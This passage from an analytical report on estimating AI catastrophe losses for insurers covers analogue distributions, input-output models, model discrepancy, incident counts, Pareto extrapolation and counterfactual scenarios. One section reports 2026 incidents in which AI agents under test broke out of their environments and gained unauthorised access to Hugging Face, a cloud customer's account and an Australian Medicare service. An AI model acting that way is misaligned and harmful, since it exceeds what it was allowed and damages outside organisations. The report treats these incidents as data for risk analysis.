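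He describes two ways to do this. In a warehouse where AI-driven robots are about to take over picking goods, the analyst could start with the distribution of picking times for older, non-AI machines and add a small probability of an extreme failure. The size of that failure would come from a heavy-tailed distribution, in which very large values are not especially rare. Alternatively, she could assume the AI system has the same distribution as the process it replaces, re-estimate the parameters as data arrive, and test whether that type of distribution still fits.

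Perrier places these distributions in a process with three stages: forecasting demand, picking goods and delivering them. He compares versions with no AI, with AI only in picking, and with AI at all three stages. Picking takes 10 units of time on average without AI. With AI it takes 8, except for a 2 percent chance of an extreme delay.

The stages also affect each other, and Perrier models this in two ways. One uses a copula, a function that links distributions so that, for example, large forecast errors tend to coincide with slow picking. The other uses a Markov chain, in which each stage is working, has a minor failure or has a major one, and its condition affects how likely the next stage is to fail. He then simulates the process many times. In the table, the value at risk is the total that 95 percent of runs stay below, and the expected shortfall is the average of the worst 5 percent.

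| Method | Measure | No AI | AI picking only | AI at all stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copula | Mean | 12.97 | 10.86 | 11.83 |
| Copula | Value at risk | 42.84 | 37.78 | 30.58 |
| Copula | Expected shortfall | 50.45 | 44.82 | 63.09 |
| Markov chain | Mean | 39.57 | 40.36 | 43.94 |
| Markov chain | Value at risk | 91.44 | 127.64 | 166.60 |
| Markov chain | Expected shortfall | 129.83 | 165.64 | 210.77 |

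Perrier concludes that AI typically lowers the average outcome but makes rare, severe failures worse. Both methods show a higher expected shortfall when AI runs every stage, but only the copula version shows a lower average. Full AI lowers the value at risk by 29 percent in one method and raises it by 82 percent in the other, so a conclusion based on that measure alone would depend on the method chosen.

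Perrier says he made up the numbers behind these results for illustration, so the results aren't evidence about real AI systems. One of the numbers also seems too small for its purpose. The AI forecaster has a 2 percent chance of an error that is meant to be extreme, but this error averages only about 3.7, so it is usually smaller than the forecaster's ordinary errors, which have a standard deviation of 10.

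More generally, the analyst borrows the ordinary part of the distribution but still has to guess the extreme part. She can correct some guesses quickly. If extreme failures happen in 2 percent of daily runs, the chance of 150 runs without one is about 5 percent, so five months without one would be fairly strong evidence that the 2 percent figure is too high. Those months would provide no evidence about how bad such a failure would be. Lookalike distributions are therefore a sensible starting point for estimating common failures, but are much less useful for catastrophes.

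### Is borrowing the only option?

Gomes (2026) makes a strong claim for analogues in *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product*, arguing that a software-as-a-service (SaaS) company has the same problem as an insurer when it sells AI subscriptions for a fixed fee but its costs depend on how much each customer uses.

In his main example, 10,000 subscribers each pay $50 a week, and serving them all costs the seller about $300,000 a week. If their usage is independent, heavy and light weeks average out, and the seller's costs exceed about $310,000 in only 1 percent of weeks. But a faulty model update could double the computing that every task uses, raising the week's costs to about $600,000, against $500,000 in fees.

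To put a probability on weeks like that, the seller needs to know how likely extreme costs for one customer are to coincide with extreme costs for another, which statisticians call tail dependence. Gomes says there are too few AI catastrophes to estimate this directly. He concludes that calibrating from cloud outages, software supply-chain incidents or faulty model releases is "the only path".

He is right that nobody can estimate tail dependence from a record of AI catastrophes that doesn't exist, but there is other evidence. One of his examples, the faulty model release, is an AI event, and the seller has records of those. Leung and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish status pages and reports on their failures. They think these make the probability of a shared model failure partly assessable, although base-rate data are sparse.

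For ordinary failures, direct evidence is better still. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) argues that insurers can price the mistakes of individual AI agents from records of what the agents did, as long as the size of claims is limited. It treats faulty model updates separately, because they hit all of a provider's customers together:

*expected yearly cost = N × m + q × N × L*

N is the number of customers, m is the ordinary yearly claims cost per customer, q is the yearly probability of a shared failure, and L is the cost of that failure per customer. With 10,000 customers, ordinary claims of $2,000 per customer, and a 1 percent yearly chance of a shared failure costing $100,000 per customer, the two terms are $20 million and $10 million. The $20 million would be fairly steady from year to year, while the $10 million is the yearly average of a $1 billion loss that happens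 about once a century. An insurer could learn m from its own records fairly soon, and would need analogues or expert judgement mainly for q and L.

An analyst also doesn't need tail dependence to estimate only what a particular failure would cost. She can assume that one provider's model fails for three days and count the firms that depend on it. Tail dependence matters more for an exceedance curve, which requires probabilities.

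Borrowing a figure from outside AI may not supply the missing number, because that figure may itself be an assumption. Lopez and Nkameni needed to know how often different cloud providers fail in the same year. For two of their five fictional providers, they assumed that a customer had a 36 percent chance of an interruption from one in a given year, a 22 percent chance from the other, and a 16 percent chance from both, which is twice the 8 percent that independence would imply. They say they chose plausible figures instead of estimating them from data because records of cloud outages are scarce.

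### Spread between industries

When a failure stops one industry, it can also stop the industries that buy from it or sell to it. Input-output models estimate this from national tables of how much each industry buys from every other.

Eling, in *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks*, compares such a model to connected water pipes, in which damage to one pipe reduces the flow to the others. The analyst chooses how much capacity each industry initially loses in an attack and how quickly it recovers, and the model calculates the effects on the rest of the economy. Eling puts the US loss at $0.54 billion to $1.26 billion for a cloud failure and $6.2 billion to $62.1 billion for an attack on hospitals. The hospital range is wide mostly because recovery is uncertain. The article is based on a paper by Eling, Elvedi and Falco (2023), *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risk Scenarios*, whose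 abstract gives $35 billion as the highest loss in any scenario. Eling doesn't explain why the article's highest figure is larger than the paper's, or compare the model with a real shock.

*In and out of lockdown* does make such a comparison. In it, Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues (2021) model the British economy during the first COVID-19 lockdown, with 55 industries. Each simulated day, every industry adjusts its workforce and orders supplies from the others to meet demand and refill its stocks. It then produces as much as its workers and supplies allow. If it can't fill all its orders, it divides what it has among its customers in proportion to what they ordered.

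The hardest part of the modeling is deciding what happens when an industry runs out of an input. In the simplest models, every industry needs all its inputs in fixed proportions. Steel companies buy restaurant meals, so closing restaurants would stop steel production in these models. Pichler and colleagues instead had industry analysts rate whether each industry could continue for two months without each of its inputs. In their model, steel production stops without iron or energy but continues without restaurants.

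On 21 May 2020, they predicted that British GDP in the second quarter would be 21.5 percent lower than at the end of 2019. The official estimate was 22.1 percent, and the median forecast of other institutions was 16.6 percent. Measured against that median with the skill formula used for hurricane losses, their forecast scores about 0.9. The forecasters did not yet know the result, which makes this a better test than most loss models have passed.

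The results for single industries were less accurate, with an average error of about 14 percentage points in the original forecast and 12 in a later version. In the later version, car production fell to about 63 percent of its normal level, but it actually fell to little more than 20 percent. Air transport fell to about 50 percent in the model and 3 percent in reality.

The total may also have been accurate partly because errors cancelled out. Pichler and colleagues tried 30 combinations of initial shocks and production rules, and found that a milder shock with stricter rules could give about the same total as a harsher shock with looser rules. With the harshest shocks and fixed proportions for all inputs, the model predicted a fall of about 50 percent. They chose not to search for the best-fitting version because, with only one real event, they would have been overfitting.

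The lockdown hit most of the economy at once, whereas an AI failure might start in one industry, and the model gives strange results for that kind of shock. When Pichler and colleagues simulated removing 80 percent of the capacity of the repair and installation industry, total output fell by about half within a month, although that industry makes up less than half a percent of the economy. The same shock to a group of other services at least six times as large reduced output by only 6 percent. No real event has tested the first result, and firms would very likely find some way around the problem.

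*Assessing the Sensitivities of Input-Output Methods* (2025), a study of power outages, recommends treating input-output estimates as an upper bound and finds that changing the assumptions can double the estimated loss of GDP. Starting from a real disaster doesn't by itself test a model. For example, *Agent-Based Disruption Simulation on an Edge-Level Product-Annotated Supply Network* (2026) uses the shaking from Japan's 2011 earthquake to decide which car-industry suppliers fail, but it simulates the effects on today's supply network rather than what happened in 2011.

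An input-output model could help estimate how a large AI failure spreads, but someone must first specify how much capacity each industry loses, which hasn't been done yet. The tables Pichler and colleagues used date from 2014, so they can't show which industries depend on today's AI services.

### Adding the discrepancy

Even a very well measured analogue is still a different kind of event. Model discrepancy is the error that remains for this reason. Losses vary by factors rather than by fixed amounts, so it is easiest to add the discrepancy on a logarithmic scale:

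*log target loss = log analogue loss + discrepancy*

As an illustration, suppose that cloud outages suggest a median loss of $5 billion for a particular AI failure. The uncertainty in that figure has a standard deviation of 0.3 in log10 units, which corresponds to a factor of about 2. If the logarithm of the loss follows a normal distribution, the 90 percent interval is:

*$5 billion × 10^(±1.645 × 0.3) = $1.6 billion to $15.6 billion*

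This interval would be right only if AI failures cost exactly what cloud outages do. Now add a discrepancy with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5, or a factor of about 3. If the two errors are independent, their squares add:

*√(0.3² + 0.5²) = 0.58*

The 90 percent interval widens to about $0.55 billion to $45 billion. The median is still $5 billion, but the mean rises from about $6.3 billion to $12.3 billion because the upper end rises by many more dollars than the lower end falls. The probability of a loss above $50 billion rises from about 1 in 2,300 to 1 in 23. An insurer that ignored the discrepancy would charge about half of what it needed to cover the average loss and would give almost no weight to the losses most likely to bankrupt it.

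Finding more analogues has limited benefit because it doesn't reduce the error they share. The table is based on the assumption that each analogue has an independent error of 0.3 and that all of them also differ from the AI failure in the same way.

| Number of analogues | 90% interval without discrepancy ($ billion) | 90% interval with shared discrepancy ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6–15.6 | 0.55–45 |
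| 4 | 2.8–8.8 | 0.69–36 |
| 9 | 3.4–7.3 | 0.72–34 |
| 100 | 4.5–5.6 | 0.75–33 |

With 100 cloud outages instead of four, the analyst would know very precisely what a cloud outage costs but little more about the AI failure.

Different kinds of analogue can help more, because they probably differ from the AI failure in different ways. Suppose the discrepancy of 0.5 consists of an error of 0.3 shared by all analogues and an independent error of 0.4 specific to each kind. Four analogues of different kinds, such as a cloud outage, a power cut, a payment failure and a faulty software update, would narrow the interval to about $1.1 billion to $22 billion. A less similar event can therefore be worth adding if it differs from the AI failure in ways the other analogues don't.

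The discrepancy may also tend in one direction. If AI errors typically go unnoticed for longer than the failures in the record, the target loss will tend to exceed the analogue loss. An average discrepancy of 0.3 would double the median to $10 billion.

### Who sets it, and on what evidence?

The value of 0.5 was only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. With 1.0, the interval would run from about $100 million to $260 billion.

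An analyst can get some evidence from cross-validation, by estimating each past event's loss from the others and calculating how far the logarithms of the estimated and actual losses typically differ. With a standard deviation of 0.5 in base-10 logarithms, errors larger than a factor of 10 should happen less than 5 percent of the time. Some transfers of this kind have had larger errors. The US damage function was wrong by a factor of 36 around Japan, and an estimate of WannaCry's economic loss based on NotPetya's insured share was wrong by a factor of 20.

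These cases are a biased sample, because they are memorable for being so far off, and a careful analyst would have corrected for some of the differences. The lockdown model is a more favourable case, as it was almost exactly right about the whole economy and off by a factor of about 2 on the fall in car production and air transport. But its builders had a good idea of the initial shock, and someone estimating the impact of an AI failure would not.

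Even a fair set of comparisons would probably be small. If six independent comparisons gave a standard deviation of 0.5, the true value could easily be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.96. Every comparison would also be between two events outside AI, so none would include the differences that matter most, such as unnoticed errors and the time needed to switch models. The analyst has to increase the standard deviation by judgement to account for those differences, so 0.5 looks more like a minimum than a cautious choice.

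The people who build the estimate are well placed to calculate the errors between past events, since they know the data. They are less suited to choosing the extra allowance, because they may have an interest in the result. A firm selling a model will want it to look precise, an AI company arguing against a requirement to hold more insurance would benefit from a narrow range, and an insurer could use a wide range to justify a higher premium. It would be better for someone with no stake in the result to set the allowance before seeing the final loss, and to state separately how much of the discrepancy comes from past errors and how much from judgement.

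## What do small AI incidents and near misses say about large ones?

Analysts who estimate AI losses using data from other fields need to allow for how AI differs from those fields. Data from AI's own incidents would require a smaller allowance, but the records mostly count incidents without measuring the losses, and almost all the incidents were small.

### What the records count

The public AI Incident Database includes an incident only if a journalist covers it or a volunteer submits it, so Trout and colleagues treat the number of entries as a minimum. They also use George Washington University's database of AI lawsuits, which lists 411 separate cases. Plaintiffs filed 173 of them between 2023 and 2025 over generative AI or similar systems. A filing records what someone alleges, which may differ from what happened and from what a court would award.

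METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, rates incidents by how the AI behaved. A chart in METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) places each incident according to how far an agent knowingly went beyond its user's limits and how much it did to hide this. These ratings help people judge whether they can trust an agent, but they have little to do with how much harm an incident caused, because an agent can lie repeatedly without harming anyone or wipe out a company's data through an honest mistake.

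### Three disclosures in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that the intrusion had come from a test of its own models.

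Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and brought in outside specialists, but its disclosure doesn't include the cost of this work. The number of known victims also grew. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the models had also entered a customer's account on the cloud platform Modal. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) notes that OpenAI later reported limited use of four accounts on outside services.

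Constantin (2026), in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*, reports that Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power and that OpenAI had not agreed. Developers and researchers would use it to build new defences, according to Jacobs in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*. The $100 million is therefore a request, not a measured loss. Hugging Face has about 200 staff, according to the Russian news report *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026). If all of them had worked on nothing else for ten days at $1,000 a day each, the labour would have cost $2 million. Recording the $100 million as a loss could therefore overstate the direct cost many times over.

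Later that month, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during security tests. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that a malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. There seems to be no published estimate of what this cost.

In the third case, in Australia in June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to a statistics service of Medicare, the public health insurance programme. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* says the agent reached internal files but no individual patient records. Computertrends' Czech report *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* says the incident led to a rapid government review and that ministers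 accepted all its recommendations. A database of monetary losses would probably omit both the cost of officials' time, which someone could work out, and any loss of public trust in Medicare, which has no obvious price.

### Reporting and missing denominators

The number of recorded incidents depends on how hard people look. Anthropic disclosed its breaches after an internal review that followed OpenAI's admission. OpenAI found the Medicare access in August, while reviewing its models' past activity. It then reported incidents at several other Australian services, involving a crime-mapping tool, a health reporting system and a fire-history service. A chart of incidents by disclosure date would show a sharp rise from July to September, although the Medicare access happened in June and the earliest of Anthropic's tests took place in April.

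Companies also choose what to disclose and when. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare access on 10 September, about four weeks after finding it, and later said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Computertrends says disclosure is still voluntary, though the Australian government plans to make it compulsory. OpenAI and Anthropic have said they would welcome such a law. The law would make the record more complete, but it would also make recorded incidents jump in the year it took effect, even if the agents behaved as before.

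To turn a count of incidents into a rate, an analyst needs a denominator, such as the number of tasks agents carried out. Ten break-ins in 100,000 tasks is a rate of 1 in 10,000, while ten in a billion is 1 in 100 million. The AI companies are best placed to count the tasks. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies and wants the companies to log them systematically. For analysts to calculate a rate, the companies would also have to publish the number of uneventful tasks.

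Near misses alone don't show how likely a serious incident is. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. To estimate how much such signs raise the chance of a serious breach, an analyst would have to know how many similar signs led to nothing. An investigation that works backwards from a breach will not find those, so the signs may look more predictive in hindsight than they were.

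Investigations can also be narrow. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes a 37-page report by OpenAI and a 91-page analysis by METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation. OpenAI had asked the two outside groups to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, so they couldn't count warning signs from earlier weeks.

Loss figures are missing partly because the people who know what happened aren't the ones who bear the cost. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes The Hacker*, a legal commentary, quotes the economist Alex Tabarrok, who calls the cost of such a test to outsiders a "classic externality". A loss estimate needs both OpenAI's logs of what its models did and the victims' records of their costs, including Hugging Face's, but neither side has much reason to publish its records.

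### Incidents per unit of use

Trout and colleagues get around the missing denominator by comparing the growth of AI incidents with the growth of AI use. They set an index of each to 1 for 2023 and divided the incident index by the use index. The result shows whether incidents are growing faster or slower than use, but not how many incidents there are per task.

The incident index is the average of four series:

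- entries in the AI Incident Database that involve generative or other advanced AI
- OpenAI's disclosures, which combine notices received under a European Union law on online services, its own content moderation and its reports of child abuse material
- Anthropic's disclosures, which combine banned accounts and the same kind of child abuse reports
- lawsuits over generative AI and similar systems

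The usage index has five series: the number of people using Google's Gemini, the number using ChatGPT, daily messages to ChatGPT, the number of tokens (small pieces of text or other data) that AI models process, and business spending on access to models. Business spending has double weight because the other four series mostly reflect consumer use.

To test the result, Trout and colleagues recalculated the indices with each series left out in turn.

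| Measure | Value in 2025 (2023 = 1) | Range with one series left out |
|---|---|---|
| Incident index | 3.77 | 2.54–5.94 |
| Usage index | 19.26 | 15.13–33.58 |
| Incidents relative to use | 0.196 | 0.112–0.309 |

Trout and colleagues then left out two series at a time, and the ratio fell in 35 of the 36 versions. The exception measured incidents using only the two companies' disclosures and showed a 146-fold increase in incidents, which they attribute largely to missing data for 2023.

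The ratio falls in 44 of the 45 versions, but these aren't 45 separate tests because they share most of their data. Leaving out a series also can't correct a bias that affects all of them. For example, if the share of incidents that reach any record had dropped from 10 percent in 2023 to 2 percent in 2025, that drop alone would explain the whole decline in the ratio.

Trout and colleagues discuss several such biases. Public interest in AI leads to more reports, but as AI becomes routine, journalists may ignore incidents they would once have covered. The researchers suspect that underreporting is the larger effect, which would make the fall in the ratio look too steep. Company disclosures probably have the opposite bias, because they rise when a company gets better at detecting misuse and include harms that the company prevented. Lawsuits depend partly on what lawyers think they can win. Some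 models now process far more tokens for the same task, so the token count overstates the growth in AI use.

One comparison in Trout and colleagues' appendix uses incident and usage data from a single company. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so incidents per message fell by about 12 percent. Their main ratio fell by an average of about 56 percent a year. They suggest that better detection at OpenAI may explain much of the difference, but the gap is large enough that the evidence for a decline is much stronger than the evidence for its size.

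Even a perfect version of this ratio would not estimate losses. The incident index nearly quadrupled in two years, so total losses may have risen even though incidents became rarer relative to use. Each series also weights its cases equally, so a lawsuit over a death adds no more to the index than one over copyright.

### Extrapolating from small losses

Suppose better reporting produced a clean list of small losses in dollars. An analyst could fit a curve to them and extend it to larger ones. A common choice for losses that vary enormously in size is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance of a loss falls by the same factor each time its size is multiplied by ten. For any starting amount x within the range of the curve:

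*P(loss > 1,000x, given loss > x) = 1,000^(−α)*

The parameter α (alpha) controls how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. If α is 1, a loss 1,000 times as large is 1,000 times as rare. If α is 2, it is a million times as rare.

The standard estimate of α is the number of losses divided by the sum of ln(loss ÷ x). With 30 incidents that each cost more than $100,000, and a sum of 24, the estimate is 1.25. Its standard error is roughly α ÷ √30, or 0.23, so the 95 percent range is approximately 0.80 to 1.70. The table shows what this range implies for a loss above $100 million, assuming 30 incidents above $100,000 every year.

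| α | Chance that an incident above $100,000 exceeds $100 million | Average time between such losses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1 in 250 | 8 years |
| 1.25 | 1 in 5,600 | 190 years |
| 1.70 | 1 in 126,000 | 4,200 years |

The highest chance is about 500 times the lowest. An insurer would treat a loss expected every eight years as a normal cost of business, but might ignore one expected every 4,200 years. The range also leaves open whether the average loss is finite, because a Pareto distribution with α of 1 or less has no finite average. Real losses have an upper limit, but when α is 1 or less, the average depends mostly on where the analyst sets that limit.

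More incidents would narrow the range slowly. The analyst would need about 220 incidents to reduce the 500-fold range to tenfold, and about 2,400 to reduce it to twofold. All of them would have to come from the same distribution, which is unlikely when AI systems change within months.

Gaps in the record add error. Suppose the true α is 1.25, but half of the losses between $100,000 and $1 million go unreported. The analyst would then tend to estimate α at about 1.08 and overstate the chance of a $100 million loss threefold. If private settlements hid half of the losses above $1 million instead, she would tend to get 1.36 and understate the chance by a little over half. AI incident records probably have both gaps, and nobody knows which is larger.

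All of this assumes that large losses lie on the same curve as small ones, which may not hold when many customers share a model. With an α of 1.25 and 30 incidents a year, the curve implies a $1 billion loss about once in 3,300 years. But in the earlier example of a faulty model update that hits 10,000 customers together, a loss that large happens about once a century, 33 times as often. There is a 97 percent chance that three years of records would contain no such fault and give the analyst no reason to doubt her curve.

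Agents that pass errors or malicious instructions to one another could have a similar effect, since each affected agent could affect several more. Other mechanisms would make large losses rarer than the curve suggests. A provider might withdraw a faulty model within an hour, and a firm whose own business stops can't lose more than the business is worth.

### Making past events worse

In a downward counterfactual, the analyst takes a small real incident, changes something that could plausibly have gone worse, and estimates the new loss. Gallagher Re's *A History of Near Misses*, written with CyberCube, applies this to two cyberattacks, using a six-step method adapted from a 2020 paper by Lin and colleagues. The analyst chooses an event, identifies the factors that determined its severity, decides how far each factor could have differed, makes the changes, recalculates the loss, and writes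 up the scenario. Gallagher Re lists sixteen things to consider, including how far an attack spreads, how soon someone detects it, and whether the victim pays a ransom.

The first attack, in 2021, used software from the US firm Kaseya to lock the files of about 1,500 organisations. The second, in 2022, hit the cloud company Rackspace's email service. CyberCube wrote the alternative stories and estimated the insured losses. In the table, each change comes on top of the earlier ones.

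| Event | Companies filing claims | Median insured loss ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Kaseya, baseline | 70 | 58 |
| Attack also spreads through Kaseya's online products | 399 | 451 |
| Kaseya responds slowly | 845 | 968 |
| Attack destroys data instead of locking it | 1,786 | 3,100 |
| Rackspace, baseline | 14 | 9 |
| Customers have no replacement service | 63 | 56 |
| Nobody knew about the flaw in advance | 179 | 168 |
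| Attack spreads to other Rackspace services | 1,434 | 2,148 |

The Kaseya loss grows 53-fold, mostly because of a few round-number assumptions. CyberCube doubled the number of infected companies, the time the attackers had, the share of infections that took effect, and the share of firms that suffered serious harm. With smaller increases in two other rates, this multiplies the number of claims by about 25, and the average claim roughly doubles. If CyberCube had raised those four inputs by half instead, the final loss would have been about $1 billion rather than $3.1 billion. It is hard to see what evidence would favour one choice over the other.

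CyberCube's ranges don't include this uncertainty. The 95th percentile is 19 times the 5th for the Kaseya baseline but only 1.7 times for the worst version, although an imagined event should be more uncertain than a real one. The ranges probably reflect mostly which firms happen to be hit once the inputs are fixed, and that variation averages out when there are more victims. The baselines are also model output, so the study doesn't compare even its starting points with what insurers paid.

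CyberCube's *Understanding Cyber Tail Risk with Counterfactual Analysis* does the same with two more events, this time for US policies that cover only cyber risks. In the SolarWinds attack, which became public in 2020, spies placed a backdoor in software that thousands of organisations used. CyberCube first supposed that the attackers wanted money or destruction rather than secrets, and estimated a loss of more than $1 billion. It then extended the attack to all affected users and estimated a median loss of $10 billion. Finally, it replaced SolarWinds with a larger supplier, VMware, and estimated a median loss of $17.1 billion.

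For WannaCry, CyberCube removed Microsoft's early warning, then the kill switch that a researcher had used to stop the attack, and then any immediate fix. With all three gone, the median loss was $11.5 billion. Making the malware more sophisticated raised the median to $34.8 billion, though CyberCube says this last change departs further from the real event than the others.

CyberCube then looked up both losses on its exceedance curve. The $11.5 billion loss corresponds to a 1-in-100-year event and the $34.8 billion loss to about a 1-in-1,100-year event. These frequencies cover losses of that size from any cause in CyberCube's model, not the probability that WannaCry would have caused them. CyberCube denies that the world "nearly missed" a 1-in-1,000-year event in 2017.

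### The Hugging Face break-in, made worse

The same method works for an AI incident. The example below starts with the $2 million of staff time from the earlier calculation, and its dollar amounts and numbers of firms are invented.

| Cumulative change | Added cost | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | $2 million |
| Nobody notices for a month, and 20,000 customers spend $1,000 each checking their accounts | $20 million | $22 million |
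| The intruder alters a popular model, and 2,000 firms spend $50,000 each replacing it | $100 million | $122 million |
| The altered model gives slightly wrong answers for three months, which costs each firm another $450,000 | $900 million | $1.02 billion |

The first change requires only bad luck or a slower response. The intrusion took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since improved its alerts so serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day. The second requires an intruder with a different aim, since Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models. The third also depends on how well the firms check their own systems.

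The $1.02 billion total is a poor estimate, but calculating it shows which numbers matter and who could supply them. For example, Hugging Face could use its download records to replace the guess of 2,000 firms with a count of the accounts that fetch a popular model in a typical month. The table also shows that the largest cost comes from unnoticed errors, so an insurer whose model covers only interrupted service would miss almost all of the loss.

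### Are imagined losses evidence?

Nobody suffered these losses, so they can't count as data, but a counterfactual can still show what a model leaves out. CyberCube says its counterfactual versions of SolarWinds and WannaCry were not in its own catalogue of simulated events or in anyone else's. It also lists factors its calculation ignores, such as policy exclusions for acts of war and emergency help of the kind the owner of Change Healthcare gave its customers in 2024, which may have prevented many claims.

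Counterfactuals also extend the range of losses that an insurer considers. Gallagher Re argues that starting from a real event makes them easier to explain to sceptical managers than wholly invented scenarios. That seems right, though a familiar starting point can also make a doubtful outcome look more credible than it is.

Small AI incidents and near misses can't provide frequencies for large ones. In the Gallagher Re study, CyberCube remarks that an extreme event might be only two or three steps away from a past one, but the number of steps doesn't determine the probability. If the worst version required three independent changes, each with a 50 percent chance, its probability would have been 1 in 8. At 5 percent each, it would have been 1 in 8,000. An analyst can also change the number of steps by describing the same scenario in more or less detail. The NRC's staff attached probabilities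 to nuclear near misses using failure rates for pumps and valves, but few comparable figures exist for AI.

Counterfactuals also do not independently confirm a model. Gallagher Re suggests that they reduce bias in validation, because modellers otherwise calibrate and test their models on the same few attacks. But the losses in its examples come from CyberCube's model, so testing that model against them would compare it with itself. Testing a competitor's model would show only whether the two firms agree.

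Gallagher Re also lists expanding "claims books and loss catalogues" as a benefit. This is safe only if the imagined losses stay separate from the real ones. In the Pareto example, 30 real incidents gave a 1-in-5,600 chance that a loss above $100,000 would exceed $100 million. Adding one imagined $100 million loss would raise that chance to about 1 in 1,000, and adding three would raise it to about 1 in 160. The estimate would then depend mainly on how many imagined losses the analyst added.

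## What tests can an AI impact model face before a catastrophe?

An AI impact model can be tested in several ways before a catastrophe, though not against imagined losses. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, explains the basic difficulty that nobody can show a risk model is valid without comparing it with the outcomes it exists to help people avoid. The workshop didn't resolve this, but participants suggested testing parts of a model separately. Modellers can run other tests too, and they should start with the cheapest, because paying for a survey is pointless if the program treats hours as days.

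### Code, units and components

The first test is whether the program does the arithmetic its builder intended. For the failed AI service, 10,000 firms that each lose $50,000 a day for two days should give a total loss of $1 billion. An outage of zero days should cost nothing, and doubling the number of firms should double the loss. If the program treats hours as days, the loss will be 24 times too high.

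The modeller should also rerun the simulation with different random numbers, a check that Grewal and Cartagena include in their guide to validating cyber models. In 10,000 simulated years, about 50 should contain a loss above the 200-year level, but chance could easily make it 36 or 64, so the figure she reports as the 200-year loss could be anything from roughly a 160-year to a 280-year loss. Simulating more years would narrow this range. None of these checks would reveal that the daily cost should have been $5,000.

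A modeller can also compare individual inputs with measurements. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers use chaos testing where it applies, deliberately breaking part of a system to see how the rest responds. A firm could cut off its main AI provider for an afternoon and time how long its staff take to move the work to another. If the model's input for switching time is an hour or less and most firms in a trial need two days, that input is wrong.

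A survey can test a model's assumption about how many firms depend on one provider. If 70 firms in a random sample of 200 could not work without it, the share is 35 percent, give or take about 7 percentage points. That would refute an assumption of 60 percent, as long as the firms know which provider their software uses.

For misuse, Jackson and colleagues suggest randomised trials that measure how much an AI model helps novices with a task such as a hacking challenge. The modeller should write down what her impact model predicts for the trial before she uses the result to improve it.

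These tests cover one firm or one person at a time. In a real outage, thousands of firms would turn to the same backup provider on the same day, and it might not have enough capacity. Switching times from the trials could then be far too short for a catastrophe, even if they are accurate for a single firm.

Modellers can also be overconfident about a component with plenty of data. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) compares forecasts of yearly disk failures with the actual counts in nine later years. One model's 95 percent intervals contained only 47 percent of the actual counts. More than a quarter of the counts were above the interval and more than a quarter were below it, so raising or lowering all the forecasts would not have fixed this.

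### Varying the inputs

Sensitivity testing shows which inputs affect the estimate most. In an earlier example, a five-day outage cost one firm $180,000. The firm initially lost $50,000 a day, a backup that started after two days cut the daily loss to 40 percent of that amount, and recovery took two more days. The table shows the total loss when one input changes and the others stay the same.

| Input | Values tried | Loss to the firm |
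|---|---|---|
| Initial daily cost | $25,000–$100,000 | $90,000–$360,000 |
| Days before the backup starts | 1–4 | $150,000–$240,000 |
| Share of the cost that remains with the backup | 30–50% | $160,000–$200,000 |
| Recovery days | 1–4 | $170,000–$200,000 |

A modeller with money for one study should spend it on the daily cost. As Jackson and colleagues point out, an error in an input matters less if large changes to that input barely affect the result. But the modeller may have left out something that would make the result change more. This formula keeps the daily cost constant until the backup starts, whereas a real firm might fall further behind each day.

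Changing one input at a time also ignores the possibility that several are wrong together. Five inputs form 10 pairs that could be related, and ten inputs form 45. Jackson and colleagues say that most current models assume that inputs are independent, which is rarely justified.

Assuming that input errors are independent can make an estimate look much more precise. The $1 billion outage estimate had three inputs, each uncertain by a factor of two. If those factors are 95 percent ranges and the errors are independent, the loss has a 95 percent range of about $300 million to $3.3 billion. If the errors always go in the same direction, the range is $125 million to $8 billion. The errors are probably related, since a modeller who underestimates how many firms use a service may also underestimate how much each relies on it. Varying the inputs can show that a narrow range is unjustified, but the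 true loss could still lie outside the wider one.

### Comparing independent models

Two teams could independently estimate the loss from the same scenario. If one arrives at $1 billion and the other at $10 billion, at least one of them is badly wrong. Each team should submit the components of its estimate as well as the total, so that an outsider can see whether the teams disagree about the number of firms, the duration or the daily cost.

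As with the cyber models, agreement between models is weaker evidence, but it is more convincing when the models differ in design. Grewal and Cartagena report that some cyber modellers build up losses from detailed data on individual firms, while others start from an insurer's share of the market.

Jackson and colleagues suggest averaging several models and giving more weight to those that have predicted well. Weather forecasters can do this because they see new outcomes every day, but AI loss models have no comparable record for calculating the weights.

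They also argue that models needn't agree on dollar amounts if they agree on which safeguards would reduce losses most. This is reasonable for someone choosing between safeguards, but an insurer still needs the dollar amount to set a premium. Models can also agree by chance. Two models that ranked three safeguards at random would give the same order one time in six.

### Blind hindcasts

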